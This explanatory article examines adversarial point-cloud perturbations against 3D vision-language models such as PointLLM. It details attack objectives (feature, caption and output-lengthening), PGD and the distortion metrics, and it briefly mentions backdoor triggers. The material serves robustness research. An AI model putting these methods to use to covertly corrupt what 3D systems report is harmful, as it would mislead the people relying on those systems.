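# Adversarial perturbations of 3D point clouds given to vision-language models

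## Point clouds, the models that read them, and adversarial examples

A 3D vision-language model (3D VLM) takes a 3D shape and a text prompt and replies in text. If the shape is a chair and the prompt is "What is this?", the model should reply that it is a chair. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, calculated to make a model fail. Some 3D VLMs read a shape directly as a list of points. To attack these models, someone shifts the points slightly, ideally so little that a person looking at the object sees nothing odd.

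Researchers were attacking point-cloud classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list, by 2019 at the latest. Two later studies extend the attacks to models that write text. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu and Cheung (2026) made two such models misdescribe objects. In *Infinite Babble*, Sun, Hong and colleagues (2026) made four models write much longer answers than the prompt called for. In both studies the attacker changes only the points' positions, so most of what follows depends on what happens to a point's coordinates between the input file and the model's answer.

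### Points and surfaces

Designers usually store a 3D object as a mesh, which is a list of vertices joined into polygons that form the object's surface. A point cloud is a set of points that samples the surface, with no polygons joining them. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes three more numbers for red, green and blue. Depth cameras and laser scanners produce point clouds directly. To make one from a mesh, a program picks random spots on the polygons, favouring large polygons so that the points spread evenly, and copies the colour at each spot. The clouds that come with PointLLM, the main model in both attack studies, were made this way. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) describes them as having 8,192 points per object and six numbers per point.

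That makes a table of 8,192 rows, and shuffling the rows doesn't change the object. In an image, by contrast, each pixel has a fixed place in a grid and fixed neighbours. A network that reads points has to compute from the coordinates which points are neighbours, and it needs operations that give the same result in any order, such as taking a maximum. An attacker can therefore change which points count as a point's neighbours by moving it, whereas recolouring a pixel never changes its neighbours.

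Before a point cloud goes into a model, a program usually centres it at the origin and divides all coordinates by the distance to the farthest point. The cloud then just fits inside a sphere of radius 1, so a teaspoon and a bus end up the same size. Moving a point by 0.1 therefore means moving it a tenth of the sphere's radius, whatever the object.

### One object's path through PointLLM

*PointLLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) connects a point encoder to a language model through a projector. The encoder turns the point cloud into vectors, and the projector converts those vectors into a form that the language model accepts.

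The encoder is Point-BERT (Yu, Tang et al., 2021), a network modelled on the text model BERT. It first chooses centres by farthest point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen. This spreads the centres over the whole mug, including its thin handle. The encoder then groups each centre with the points nearest to it.

Xu and colleagues report 513 output vectors but don't explain the grouping. According to Iskandar and colleagues, 512 of them represent groups of points, and one, called the class token, represents the whole object. The size of each group is less certain. Yu and colleagues put 32 points in each group when they worked with clouds of 1,024 and 2,048 points. If PointLLM kept that size, its 512 groups would contain 16,384 points counting repeats, so each of the cloud's 8,192 points would belong to two groups on average.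 Yu and colleagues note that groups often overlap, unlike image patches, so moving one point can change several vectors at once.

Within each group, the encoder subtracts the centre's coordinates from those of every point, which leaves the local shape without its position. A small network turns each point into a vector separately, and the encoder keeps only the largest value of each component across the group. Taking the maximum makes the order of the points irrelevant. It also means that some points may contribute nothing to the group's vector, while others determine several components. A second small network encodes the centre's position, and the encoder adds the result to the group's vector. Twelve transformer layers then combine information across groups. For the mug, the encoder outputs 513 vectors of 384 numbers each.

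The projector has three linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, and it widens each vector to the size of the language model's word vectors. Xu and colleagues give that size as 5,120 for both versions of PointLLM, but the released 7-billion-parameter version uses 4,096, according to Hugging Face's *PointLLM_7B_v1.2 / config.json*. The projector outputs 513 point tokens, which go into the language model, Vicuna, between two special markers and before the user's question. The released model has 2,048 positions, so the mug alone takes up about a quarter of them.

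Vicuna then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of 32,003. In the procedure that Xu and colleagues describe, it selects the most probable entry as the next token and adds it to the input for the following step. It stops when it selects a special end token. Apart from a hard cap, only the model's own output determines the length of the answer, a weakness that Sun and colleagues exploit.

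Every step from coordinates to probabilities is differentiable except the choice of centres and neighbours, so one can calculate how a tiny shift of any point would change the probability of any word. Liu and Cheung picked their two models for this reason. The groups formed by choosing centres and neighbours stay the same under small shifts, then change abruptly when one point overtakes another, and the calculation does not predict these changes.

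### The other victim models

Liu and Cheung attacked PointLLM and GPT4Point. Sun and colleagues attacked PointLLM, X-InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-3D and GreenPLM. These five models differ mostly in what connects the encoder to the language model.

In *GPT4Point*, Qi, Fang and colleagues (2023) used a Q-Former as this connector, an idea taken from the image model BLIP-2. A Q-Former is a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors that collect information from the encoder's output. In *MiniGPT-3D*, Tang, Han and colleagues (2024) reused BLIP-2's trained Q-Former, reasoning that points and images are both visual and therefore closer to each other than points and text are. They also added several alternative sets of queries and a small network that chooses among them for each object. Training MiniGPT-3D took 27 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with 213 hours of data-centre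 GPU time for the larger PointLLM.

| Model | Point encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | Point-BERT | Three-layer projector | Vicuna, 7 or 13 billion parameters |
| GPT4Point | Point-BERT | Q-Former and one linear layer | OPT (2.7 billion parameters in the attacks) or FlanT5 |
| MiniGPT-3D | Point-BERT | Two-layer projector, BLIP-2's Q-Former, second projector | Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters |

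X-InstructBLIP is a framework for attaching several kinds of input to one language model. Xue, Yu and colleagues (2023) used it in *ULIP-2* to connect Point-BERT to a language model while keeping both models' parameters fixed. Sun and colleagues describe GreenPLM as lightweight and say it needs only 12% of the usual amount of training data.

At least three of the five models use Point-BERT, and X-InstructBLIP also uses it, in the version that Xue and colleagues built. The five models therefore differ a good deal in their connectors and language models but hardly at all in their encoders. A weakness they share could come from Point-BERT, and a perturbation may transfer from one model to another because both begin with the same kind of grouping.

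### Models that render, and models without an encoder

An older way to give a language model a 3D object is to render it as images and use a model that can interpret them. 3D-LLM does this with several views. Images lose depth and hide parts of the object behind others, and Xu and colleagues show an image model mistaking a laptop, seen from one side, for a letter of the alphabet. Averaged over two datasets and two prompts, their larger model named 53.4% of objects correctly, compared with 44.2% for LLaVA, an image model of the same size given a single view. To fool a system that uses rendered images, a perturbation would have to change the images enough to alter the model's answer, which is a different problem from changing groups of points. Neither attack study includes such a system.

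Some 2026 models drop the pretrained encoder. In *Unleashing the Value of Raw Point Clouds for 3D Understanding with LLMs*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that an encoder trained for another purpose discards details that a later question may depend on. They say two earlier encoder-free designs also lose too much detail. ENEL repeatedly compresses and rebuilds the points' features, and SAGE, introduced by Paul and colleagues (2026) in *Point Cloud as a Foreign Language for Multi-modal Large Language Model*, replaces each feature with the closest entry in a finite codebook. Chen, Yu and colleagues' own model, PointTool, passes groups of points almost directly to the language model, which then relates them to one another.

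The label "encoder-free" is slightly too strong, because PointTool still uses farthest point sampling, nearest neighbours and a maximum over each group, and in the first stage of training it learns to imitate Point-BERT's features. It omits the stack of transformer layers between the groups and the language model. It is unknown whether this makes such a model easier or harder to fool, since all five victim models are of the earlier, encoder-based kind.

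### Training and test objects

The encoder is trained first. ULIP-2 does this with contrastive learning, which brings the vector for a cloud close to the vectors for a picture and a caption of the same object, and moves it away from those of other objects. Because the original ULIP-2 handled only coordinates, *PointLLM* retrained Point-BERT from scratch with colour included, using a collection of 660,000 objects with 3,000 held back for testing, according to its supplement. The encoder was kept frozen after that.

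Xu and colleagues then trained the model in two further stages. In the first, which aligns shape and text, they trained only the projector and the vectors for the two new markers, using 660,000 pairs of an object and a brief description. In the second, instruction tuning, they trained the projector and the language model together on 70,000 more demanding examples that GPT-4 had written from captions: 15,000 detailed descriptions, 40,000 single questions with answers, and 15,000 longer conversations. In both stages the model learns to predict the response and its end token, so it also learns when to stop. MiniGPT-3D uses the same kinds of data in four stages.

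Liu and Cheung designed their two attacks to match the two stages. Their feature attack targets the point tokens to test the alignment of shape and text, while their caption attack targets the words to test what the model learned from instruction tuning. Iskandar and colleagues' results suggest that the attacks may not test the two stages so separately. They trained only the projector, on a mixture of both kinds of data. With Llama 3.1 as the language model, the resulting model correctly named 62.0% of the objects in a standard test set when asked "What is this?", against 54.9% for the smaller PointLLM under the same judge. The newer language model may account for part of that lead. Still, accuracy was generally no higher when they also adapted the language model for the same number of GPU hours. If so much of the ability to recognise a shape is in the encoder and projector, a caption attack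 must also work largely through them.

That test set was ModelNet40, one of two datasets that both attack studies use. It contains computer-designed models in 40 everyday categories, with 2,468 objects in the test portion. The models have no colour, so Xu and colleagues paint every point black. The other dataset, Objaverse, is larger and messier, with about 800,000 objects of all kinds, many with captions. It also supplied PointLLM's training data, while ModelNet40 tests the model on a collection it has never seen. Liu and Cheung used all 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects and 3,000 objects from Objaverse. Sun and colleagues drew only 100 at random from each, so a few extreme cases could shift their averages more.

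When a model answers in free text, its answers have to be judged before they can be scored. For ModelNet40, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT read each answer and choose the category that fitted best; if none fitted, the benchmark assigned one at random. For Objaverse, GPT-4 decided whether the answer and a human caption referred to the same type of object. By this measure, the smaller PointLLM got between 51% and 55% right without any attack, depending on dataset and prompt. If every wrong answer counts as a successful attack, the success rate is therefore near one half before any points are moved, unless the experimenters first exclude the objects that the model already gets wrong.

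### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. For a clean point cloud x, the perturbation δ is a table with one small shift for each point, and the model receives x + δ. To find δ, the attacker chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour approaches the attacker's goal, and searches for shifts that lower it. Training also lowers a loss, but it adjusts the model's parameters and leaves the data unchanged.

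An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose, such as "a guitar" for the mug. On ModelNet40, 39 of the 40 categories would count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so untargeted attacks should succeed more often. An attack on output length fits neither description well, because the attacker wants more text regardless of its content.

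The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show which way to move each coordinate of every point to lower the loss, and how steeply the loss falls. Both studies use white-box attacks on open models that anyone can download. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on an open model and hoping that it also works on the closed one. In either case, the attacker needs a way to get the altered object to the model. Sun and colleagues point to people who download 3D files from the internet because good 3D data are scarce and expensive to make.

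The standard white-box procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues established in 2017 as a test for image classifiers. It repeats two operations. The first moves every coordinate a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss. The second, the projection, pulls back any shift that has grown beyond the budget ε:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

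Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, "sign" keeps only its direction along each axis, and "clip" restricts every value to the allowed range. For example, a coordinate might start at 0.30, with a step of 0.02 and a budget of 0.1. If the gradient leads to an increase at every step, the coordinate reaches 0.40 after five steps. A sixth would bring it to 0.42, but the projection returns it to 0.40. Sun and colleagues ran 100 such steps with a budget of 0.1, both for ordinary PGD and for their own attack. The budget applies to each axis separately, so a point that moves along all three can travel up to about 0.17.

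Liu and Cheung discourage visible distortion with a penalty in the loss rather than a hard limit. They build the penalty from measures such as the Chamfer distance (the average distance between each point and its nearest counterpart in the other cloud) and adjust its weight. A heavier penalty makes the distortion subtler, but fewer attacks succeed. The other study caps every shift, so "small" means different things in the two studies and their success figures are not directly comparable.

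Scanners also misplace points, but this noise is not adversarial. Random errors are unrelated to the model's gradients, so many of their effects cancel out. Sun and colleagues tested this with random noise under the same limit of 0.1. On Objaverse, PointLLM's average answer grew from 19.8 tokens to 20.6 with noise, and to 127.5 with their calculated perturbation. The contrast was weaker on ModelNet40, where answers averaged 14.8 tokens on clean objects, 22.8 with noise and 45.9 under attack. Random shifts of this size can therefore also lengthen answers, so a fair test of an attack has to compare it with noise of equal size.

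Backdoors are a separate threat. An attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a particular trigger appears, such as a small extra ball of points beside the object. The fault is then in the model's parameters. The attacks of Liu and Cheung and of Sun and colleagues do not interfere with training. They use the model as released and calculate a new perturbation for each object.

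## What makes a change to a shape imperceptible

Liu and Cheung call the changes in their untargeted attacks "visually subtle", and Sun and colleagues call theirs "imperceptible to human observers". Both base these claims on pictures and on distances between the original and altered clouds. Researchers use at least half a dozen such distances, and the same change can be tiny by one measure and large by another.

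### How far the points moved

The l-infinity size of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any coordinate of any point. Sun and colleagues limit this size to 0.1.

The term "l2" has two uses. For a single point, it means the straight-line length of the shift, ‖δᵢ‖. For a whole cloud of N points, it combines all the shifts:

‖δ‖₂ = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_N‖²)

The L2 norm of a perturbation over the whole cloud grows with the number of points. Moving every point by 0.01 gives a norm of 0.32 for a cloud of 1,024 points and 0.91 for one of 8,192, although the two changes would look equally large.

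Both sizes compare each point with its own old position. A viewer can't make that comparison because the points aren't labelled. If two points of the same colour swap places, both sizes increase but the picture doesn't change.

### How far apart the two clouds are

Chamfer distance avoids this problem by looking for the nearest point, whichever it is. For an original cloud P and an altered cloud Q:

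CD(P, Q) = mean over p in P of min ‖p − q‖ + mean over q in Q of min ‖q − p‖

The Chamfer distance is based on the distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud. Many papers, including *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024), square these distances before averaging them, but *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) does not. Squaring turns a distance of 0.02 into 0.0004, so a Chamfer figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

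Hausdorff distance takes the same nearest-point distances and keeps only the largest one, in either direction. One stray point is enough to determine it.

### Curvature and spacing

Lou and colleagues estimate curvature at a point p from its k nearest neighbours. They draw a line from p to each neighbour q and measure how far it tilts out of the surface:

C(p) = mean over neighbours q of |cos(angle between q − p and the surface normal at p)|

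On a flat tabletop C is 0, and at the tip of a spike it approaches 1. They then take the standard deviation of C among the neighbours of each point, which is high where the surface is intricate. Nampoothiry and colleagues compare these standard deviations before and after an attack:

CSD = ‖C_std(P) − C_std(Q)‖₂

Liu and Cheung report a figure they also call CSD, which ranges from about 1.2 to 5.1 for their classification attacks. Since C lies between 0 and 1, a single standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. Values this large must accumulate over many points, so CSD, like the whole-cloud l2 size, depends on the number of points in the cloud.

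Measures of spacing ask whether the points still cover the surface as evenly as before. A simple one counts the neighbours n(p) within a fixed radius of each point, before and after:

U = mean over p of |n_after(p) − n_before(p)| / n_before(p)

*FLAT* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more elaborate score, the symmetric density metric, which combines neighbour counts with average distances to neighbours.

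### Three changes to a sphere

The differences are easy to calculate on a sphere of radius 1. If N points lie at random on the sphere, the chance that none falls within a short distance r of a given spot is about e^(−Nr²/4). The average distance from that spot to the nearest point is therefore about √(π/N), and the average squared distance is about 4/N. For 8,192 points, these averages are about 0.02 and 0.0005.

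Suppose an attacker lifts a single point 0.1 straight off the surface, slides every point 0.1 along the surface in a random direction, or moves a random half of the points onto their nearest neighbours in the other half, so that the points clump. Each Chamfer distance below is the sum of both directions.

| Measure | One point lifted | Every point slid | Half the points clumped |
|---|---|---|---|
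| Largest coordinate shift | up to 0.1 | 0.1 | up to 0.09 |
| Whole-cloud l2 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Chamfer, unsquared | 0.000015 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| Chamfer, squared | 0.0000013 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |
| Hausdorff | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Curvature | jumps at one point | almost the same | almost the same |
| Evenness of spacing | almost the same | as even as before | much less even |

A point that slides 0.1 along the sphere ends up about 0.02 from another original point. Chamfer distance therefore has a ceiling for this kind of change. Sliding the points by 0.5 would give the same 0.039, as would replacing the whole cloud with a new random sample from the original sphere.

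Of the changes compared here, only the lifted point alters the surface, yet it has by far the smallest Chamfer distance because the metric averages its displacement over 8,192 points. Roughening the surface can also give a low Chamfer distance. If half the points move 0.02 straight off the sphere, the squared Chamfer distance is about 0.00036, roughly a third of the value for a fresh sample of the smooth sphere, even though the roughening changes the surface's appearance more.

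None of these measures includes colour. When a point in a coloured cloud slides, its colour moves with it. A slide of 0.1 is five times the average gap between points on the sphere, which is enough to blur a thin painted stripe without changing the shape.

### Reading the reported figures

Sun and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.00026 for their standard setting, in which the attack may move the points represented by half of the point tokens. They give no formula, but their other figures suggest that they add squared distances in both directions. In all four settings for which they report an l2 size, the Chamfer distance is about 1.24 times the squared l2 size divided by 8,192. If the distances were not squared, a Chamfer distance of 0.00026 would mean that the nearest points were only about 0.0001 apart on average, which doesn't fit the reported l2 size of 1.31.

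If that l2 size covers the whole cloud and about half the points moved, each moved point travelled roughly 0.02, a fifth of the per-axis limit. Sliding half the sphere's points 0.02 along the surface gives a squared Chamfer distance of 0.00027, almost exactly the published figure. Lifting them off the surface gives 0.00036, as above. Real objects have more or less surface area than a sphere, so this comparison is too rough to show whether the points slid or lifted. Sun and colleagues report no Hausdorff distance, so the size of the largest spike is unknown.

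For classification, Liu and Cheung report Chamfer distances of 0.01 to 0.04 for untargeted attacks and 0.05 to 0.14 for targeted ones. Their text defines the measure with unsquared distances, but the penalty in their loss squares them, so the reported figures could use either. For the untargeted feature attack on PointLLM with Objaverse objects, the Chamfer distance is 0.018 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.032. If only the Chamfer figure used squared distances, the typical nearest distance would be about 0.095, which is impossible because the largest is 0.032. Either both figures use squared distances or neither does, and the definitions in the text suggest that neither does.

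On that reading, the same attack on GPT4Point gives a Chamfer distance of 0.040 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.070 on Objaverse. A fresh random sample of the unit sphere gives 0.039 and 0.07, so these two distances alone can't distinguish a damaged surface from an intact one whose points have been resampled.

The targeted attacks all have Chamfer distances above 0.039. On a sphere, sliding points along the surface could not produce distances this large if the points stayed evenly spread. The attacks' Hausdorff distances average between 0.19 and 0.31, so the farthest stray point is typically 10 to 15% of the sphere's diameter from the nearest point in the other cloud. Liu and Cheung describe the targeted distortions as more noticeable. Their Chamfer penalty can have done little to prevent this, since they gave it a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for each of the other two terms.

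The reported changes in Sun and colleagues' attack are 40 to 150 times smaller than those in Liu and Cheung's untargeted attacks, mostly because Sun and colleagues report squared distances. An average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance, so their 0.00026 corresponds to at most 0.023 unsquared, and to about 0.016 on the sphere, which is within Liu and Cheung's untargeted range. Neither paper states how the objects were scaled, although both use 8,192 points and probably the unit-sphere scaling that the models expect. We can conclude from these figures that the typical shifts are similar in size, but not which attack is subtler.

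Comparisons with older work on classifiers are even riskier. *FLAT*, for example, uses 1,024 points in a cube with sides of length 1. For a sphere that just fits in that cube, a fresh random sample gives a squared Chamfer distance of about 0.002, twice the figure for 8,192 points on the larger sphere.

### Constraints developed on classifiers

Early attacks on point-cloud classifiers used limits taken from image attacks and produced clouds with obvious outliers. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) tried projecting every moved point back onto the mesh triangle it came from, which preserves the shape and changes only the density of the sampled points. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* that this also weakens the attack. Their own attack, GeoA³, lets points leave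 the surface but penalises Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and changes in local curvature.

That removed many of the spikes but left the spacing uneven. Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, showed examples in which GeoA³ had disturbed the local arrangement of points, and judged them easy for people to notice. Their own attack moved each point only along its surface normal, within a strict limit.

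Three later constraints come from a group led by Keke Tang (not the Tang of MiniGPT-3D). *FLAT* tries to preserve spacing. It takes 20 regions of radius r = 0.1 and calculates a simplified flux for each, a term borrowed from the physics of flows. If a point lies at distance a from the centre of its region, and its shift has length σ and makes an angle θ with the line from the centre to the point, the published formula reduces to:

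Φ = sum over points of σ · √(r² − a² sin²θ) / r

The sum is smallest when every shift is at right angles to the line from the point to the centre, so that points move around the centre rather than towards or away from it. The attack turns the shifts in this direction in regions with above-median flux. But a shift straight off the surface is also roughly at right angles to that line, so low flux doesn't by itself keep points on the surface.

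The group also tried penalising the density score directly. This improved the score slightly, from 0.097 to 0.084, but it raised the number of iterations the attack needed from 8 to 15 and more than quadrupled the Hausdorff distance.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2024) argued in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* that people notice points leaving the surface, and that larger movements are acceptable if the points stay on it. They trained a denoising network that gives the direction back to the surface from any location in space. During the attack, they pulled each point in that direction, more strongly the farther it had moved. With the pull, the squared Chamfer distance fell from 0.00023 to 0.00011, and the l2 size of the perturbation over the whole cloud fell from 0.72 to 0.37. The points stayed closer to the surface but also moved only about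 half as far, so the experiment doesn't really test whether larger movements along the surface are acceptable.

*Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack on local coordinates. The method divides space into tetrahedra, with smaller ones where the cloud is dense or strongly curved. Four weights that add up to 1 describe each point's position relative to the corners of its tetrahedron, and the attack penalizes changes to these weights. While a tetrahedron stays fixed, the weights change in proportion to the point's shift, so the penalty is in effect an l2 penalty that is stronger in smaller tetrahedra. Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the special lattice, because when added to IFGM, a simple gradient attack, a version with ordinary cubes cut the squared Chamfer distance from 0.00040 to 0.00011, while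 the full lattice method cut it to 0.00007.

The three papers report identical figures for the older attacks, so their results can appear in one table. All the attacks below fooled PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, on every ModelNet40 object.

| Attack and what it constrains | Chamfer (× 0.0001) | Hausdorff (× 0.01) | Whole-cloud l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.16 | 5.03 | 0.98 |
| GeoA³: curvature | 4.65 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
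| FLAT: spacing | 1.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Point-to-surface field | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| IFGM with lattice coordinates | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The Hausdorff column probably contains squared distances. If FLAT's 0.0037 were not squared, it would be smaller than the typical nearest distance of about 0.01 implied by its Chamfer figure. Its square root, 0.06, is plausible.

GeoA³ moves the points farther in total than PGD does, yet its Hausdorff distance is a tenth as large, so total movement doesn't reliably indicate outliers. The last three attacks have lower values than GeoA³ in every column, which makes them better by these measures but doesn't show whether spacing, closeness to the surface or plain distance matters most to a viewer.

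### Attacks on topology

Topo-ADV targets the number of separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape, which the other constraints don't address. A point cloud has none of these until one decides which points to join. Persistent homology joins them at every scale, starting with the closest, and records when each piece, loop or hollow appears and disappears. A long-lived loop probably belongs to the object, like the hole in a mug's handle, while a short-lived one is probably an accident of sampling.

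Nampoothiry and colleagues build a loss from these lifetimes. The attack briefly shortens the longest lifetimes, then lengthens them. Penalties on Chamfer distance, surface normals, curvature and uneven movement preserve the shape, and a projection removes the part of each shift along the surface normal.

That projection keeps a point on the surface's tangent plane, which is close to the surface only for short shifts. The attack allows shifts of up to 0.55. On a unit sphere, a point that moved this far along its tangent plane would end up 0.14 above the surface. The reported Chamfer distance on ModelNet40 is only 0.0024, but the Hausdorff distance is 0.23. This suggests that a few points move a long way, like the point in the sphere example, but have little effect on the Chamfer distance because it is an average.

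The other measures also give conflicting rankings. In a comparison of eleven attacks on another classifier, DGCNN, with the ShapeNet Part dataset, Topo-ADV has the best score for spacing and the worst for CSD. Its spacing score is 0.015, while the other ten are between 0.19 and 0.25. The gap is so wide that it would be worth checking whether all eleven scores were calculated the same way. Nampoothiry and colleagues consider the combination a good compromise, arguing that people are sensitive to irregular density. If they had assumed instead that people are sensitive to bumps, the same two scores would have counted against the attack.

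It is also doubtful that the topology contributes much. Without the topological and geometric terms, the attack still fooled PointNet on 99.2% of objects, compared with 99.9% for the full version. The hollows changed, as measured by how evenly their lifetimes are distributed, but the pieces and loops hardly did.

### Evidence from human observers

Wen and colleagues offer the most developed account of what people see. They draw on perception research to argue that viewers recognise a surface from its outline, shading, texture and motion, and that the outline contributes most. A photograph's texture hides faint noise, but a bare point cloud has no texture or shading, so stray points show up as spikes along the outline. This reasoning fits ModelNet40, where every point is black, better than it fits the coloured clouds from Objaverse.

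Lou and colleagues instead start from what they call an intuition: people know how a smooth tabletop should look but not how an intricate carving should, so changes to the carving are less likely to be noticed. *FLAT* asserts that the eye easily notices uneven spacing. These ideas are all plausible, but they lead to different attacks. Experiments with viewers could test them, but few researchers have run any. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, measured perceptibility by Chamfer and Hausdorff distance, and *Topo-ADV* and the three papers from Keke Tang's group also rely on distances and pictures.

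Wen and colleagues are an exception because they collected preferences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Preferences can rank attacks by how good their results look, but the best-looking altered cloud may still look altered. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) describes a more direct test, in which 20 participants saw clean and altered clouds mixed at random. Those alterations were backdoor triggers, though, so the test is weak evidence about perturbations calculated for one object at a time.

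Neither of the two studies of 3D VLMs reports testing whether people notice the changes. Their figures show that the altered points lie close to the original ones on average in untargeted and output-length attacks, but not that the changes are imperceptible. Whether a person would notice a change also depends on how software draws the cloud, since large dots can hide a shift that would be visible with smaller ones.

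Whether people notice a change also depends on whether they can see the original. Someone who downloads a 3D file, as in Sun and colleagues' scenario, never does, so an attacker only needs a shape that looks like a normal object. A slightly thicker chair leg could go unnoticed even though the change would be large by every distance measure in this section. A useful experiment would show people one cloud at a time, some altered and some freshly resampled from the untouched surface, and ask whether each had been tampered with.

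## Attacks that change what the model says about an object

Liu and Cheung tested untargeted and targeted versions of their feature attack (which they call the vision attack) and their caption attack. The untargeted feature attack made PointLLM and GPT4Point name the wrong kind of object in 85% to 94% of cases. Targeted attacks of either kind succeeded in only 12% to 21% of cases.

### The objective

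All four attacks search for the perturbation δ that minimises a sum of two losses:

L_adv(x + δ) + λ · L_dis(x, x + δ)

L_adv is the attack loss. L_dis, the distortion loss, rises as the shape becomes more deformed, and λ sets its weight in the sum L_adv + λL_dis. Suppose one perturbation has an attack loss of 0.2 and a distortion loss of 0.5, while a gentler one has losses of 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the sums are 0.45 and 0.65, so the stronger attack is better. With λ = 2, they are 1.2 and 0.8, so the gentler one is better.

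The four attacks differ only in L_adv. The distortion loss, taken from Lou and colleagues' attack on classifiers, combines the size and location of the shifts with the Chamfer distance. Liu and Cheung also use that attack's method of choosing regions and smoothing the shifts within them.

### The feature attack

Let f(x) stand for the point tokens of the clean cloud and f(x + δ) for those of the altered one. The attack compares them by cosine similarity:

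cos(f(x), f(x + δ)) = f(x) · f(x + δ) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + δ)‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The untargeted attack minimises this number as its loss, which turns the tokens away from their original direction.

The targeted attack first picks an object, x_tar, at random from a different category. Its loss is 1 − cos(f(x_tar), f(x + δ)), which reaches 0 when the altered cloud's tokens point in the same direction as the target's.

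An attacker can compute both losses without a caption, a prompt or the language model, so each step takes much less computation than one that runs through Vicuna's 7 billion parameters. In principle, the same altered cloud should also disturb the answer to any question about the object, although Liu and Cheung don't report trying several questions on one cloud.

The untargeted version needs to start from a small perturbation, perhaps a random one. For the clean cloud (δ = 0), the similarity is exactly 1, its highest possible value, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. The published pseudocode initialises δ but doesn't specify how.

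It is also unclear how the attack combines the tokens, because the formula treats f(x) as one vector and PointLLM produces 513. If the attack compares them token by token, the targeted version has to reproduce the target's tokens in the same order. Farthest point sampling sets that order, and it would select points from the parts of a mug and a guitar in unrelated sequences.

### The caption attack

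The probability of a whole caption c is the product of the probabilities of its words (strictly, its tokens), each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(c) = sum over l of log p(c_l | c_1, …, c_(l−1), x + δ, prompt)

The untargeted attack minimises this sum for the correct caption. The targeted attack maximises it for a caption of the target object, which makes that caption more probable.

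If a model gives the three words of the caption "a blue mug" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the untargeted caption loss is the natural logarithm of their product, 0.09, which is −2.4. If the attack cuts the probability of "mug" to 0.001, the loss falls to −9.2, but the model might now write "a blue cup", which is still right. Cutting the probability again, to 0.000001, would lower the loss by another 6.9 without changing the answer. Unlike cosine similarity, which can't fall below −1, this loss has no lower limit, so the search can keep lowering the probability of a word that the model has already stopped using.

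Another weakness is that each term of the loss assumes the model has already written the earlier words of the given caption. In use, the model continues from its own words, so once its first few words differ from the caption, the later terms apply to a sentence it is no longer writing.

Liu and Cheung matched the feature attack to the first stage of training and the caption attack to the second. Another experiment by Iskandar and colleagues suggests that what a model learns in the two stages is hard to separate. They trained a projector together with small add-on weights in the language model, then removed the add-ons. Scores generally dropped, but some were still higher than PointLLM's. Training on the two kinds of data in sequence rather than mixed raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. It is therefore better to think of the two attacks as targeting two places in the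 finished model than as testing two stages of its training.

### Searching for the lightest distortion that works

Some objects are easier to disguise than others, so a single value of λ would distort some clouds more than necessary and leave others unfooled. For the main classification results, Liu and Cheung searched for a suitable value for each object:

1. Discard the object if the model names it wrongly before any attack.
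2. Choose a starting λ between 0 and a fixed maximum, and run 100 steps of gradient descent.
3. If the attack succeeded, make the current λ the new lower bound. If it failed, make it the new upper bound.
4. Move λ to the midpoint of the two bounds and run another 100 steps, for ten rounds in all.

For example, if λ starts at 8 in a range of 0 to 16, a success raises it to 12, and a failure at 12 then lowers it to 10. The interval halves each time. In the pseudocode, each round continues from the previous round's perturbation, so the perturbation at the end of the tenth round is the result of 1,000 steps.

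If the attack on an object fails in every round, λ halves each time and is 1/512 of its starting value by the tenth. The penalty then barely limits how much the attack can distort the shape, so a heavy penalty is unlikely to explain why most targeted attacks failed.

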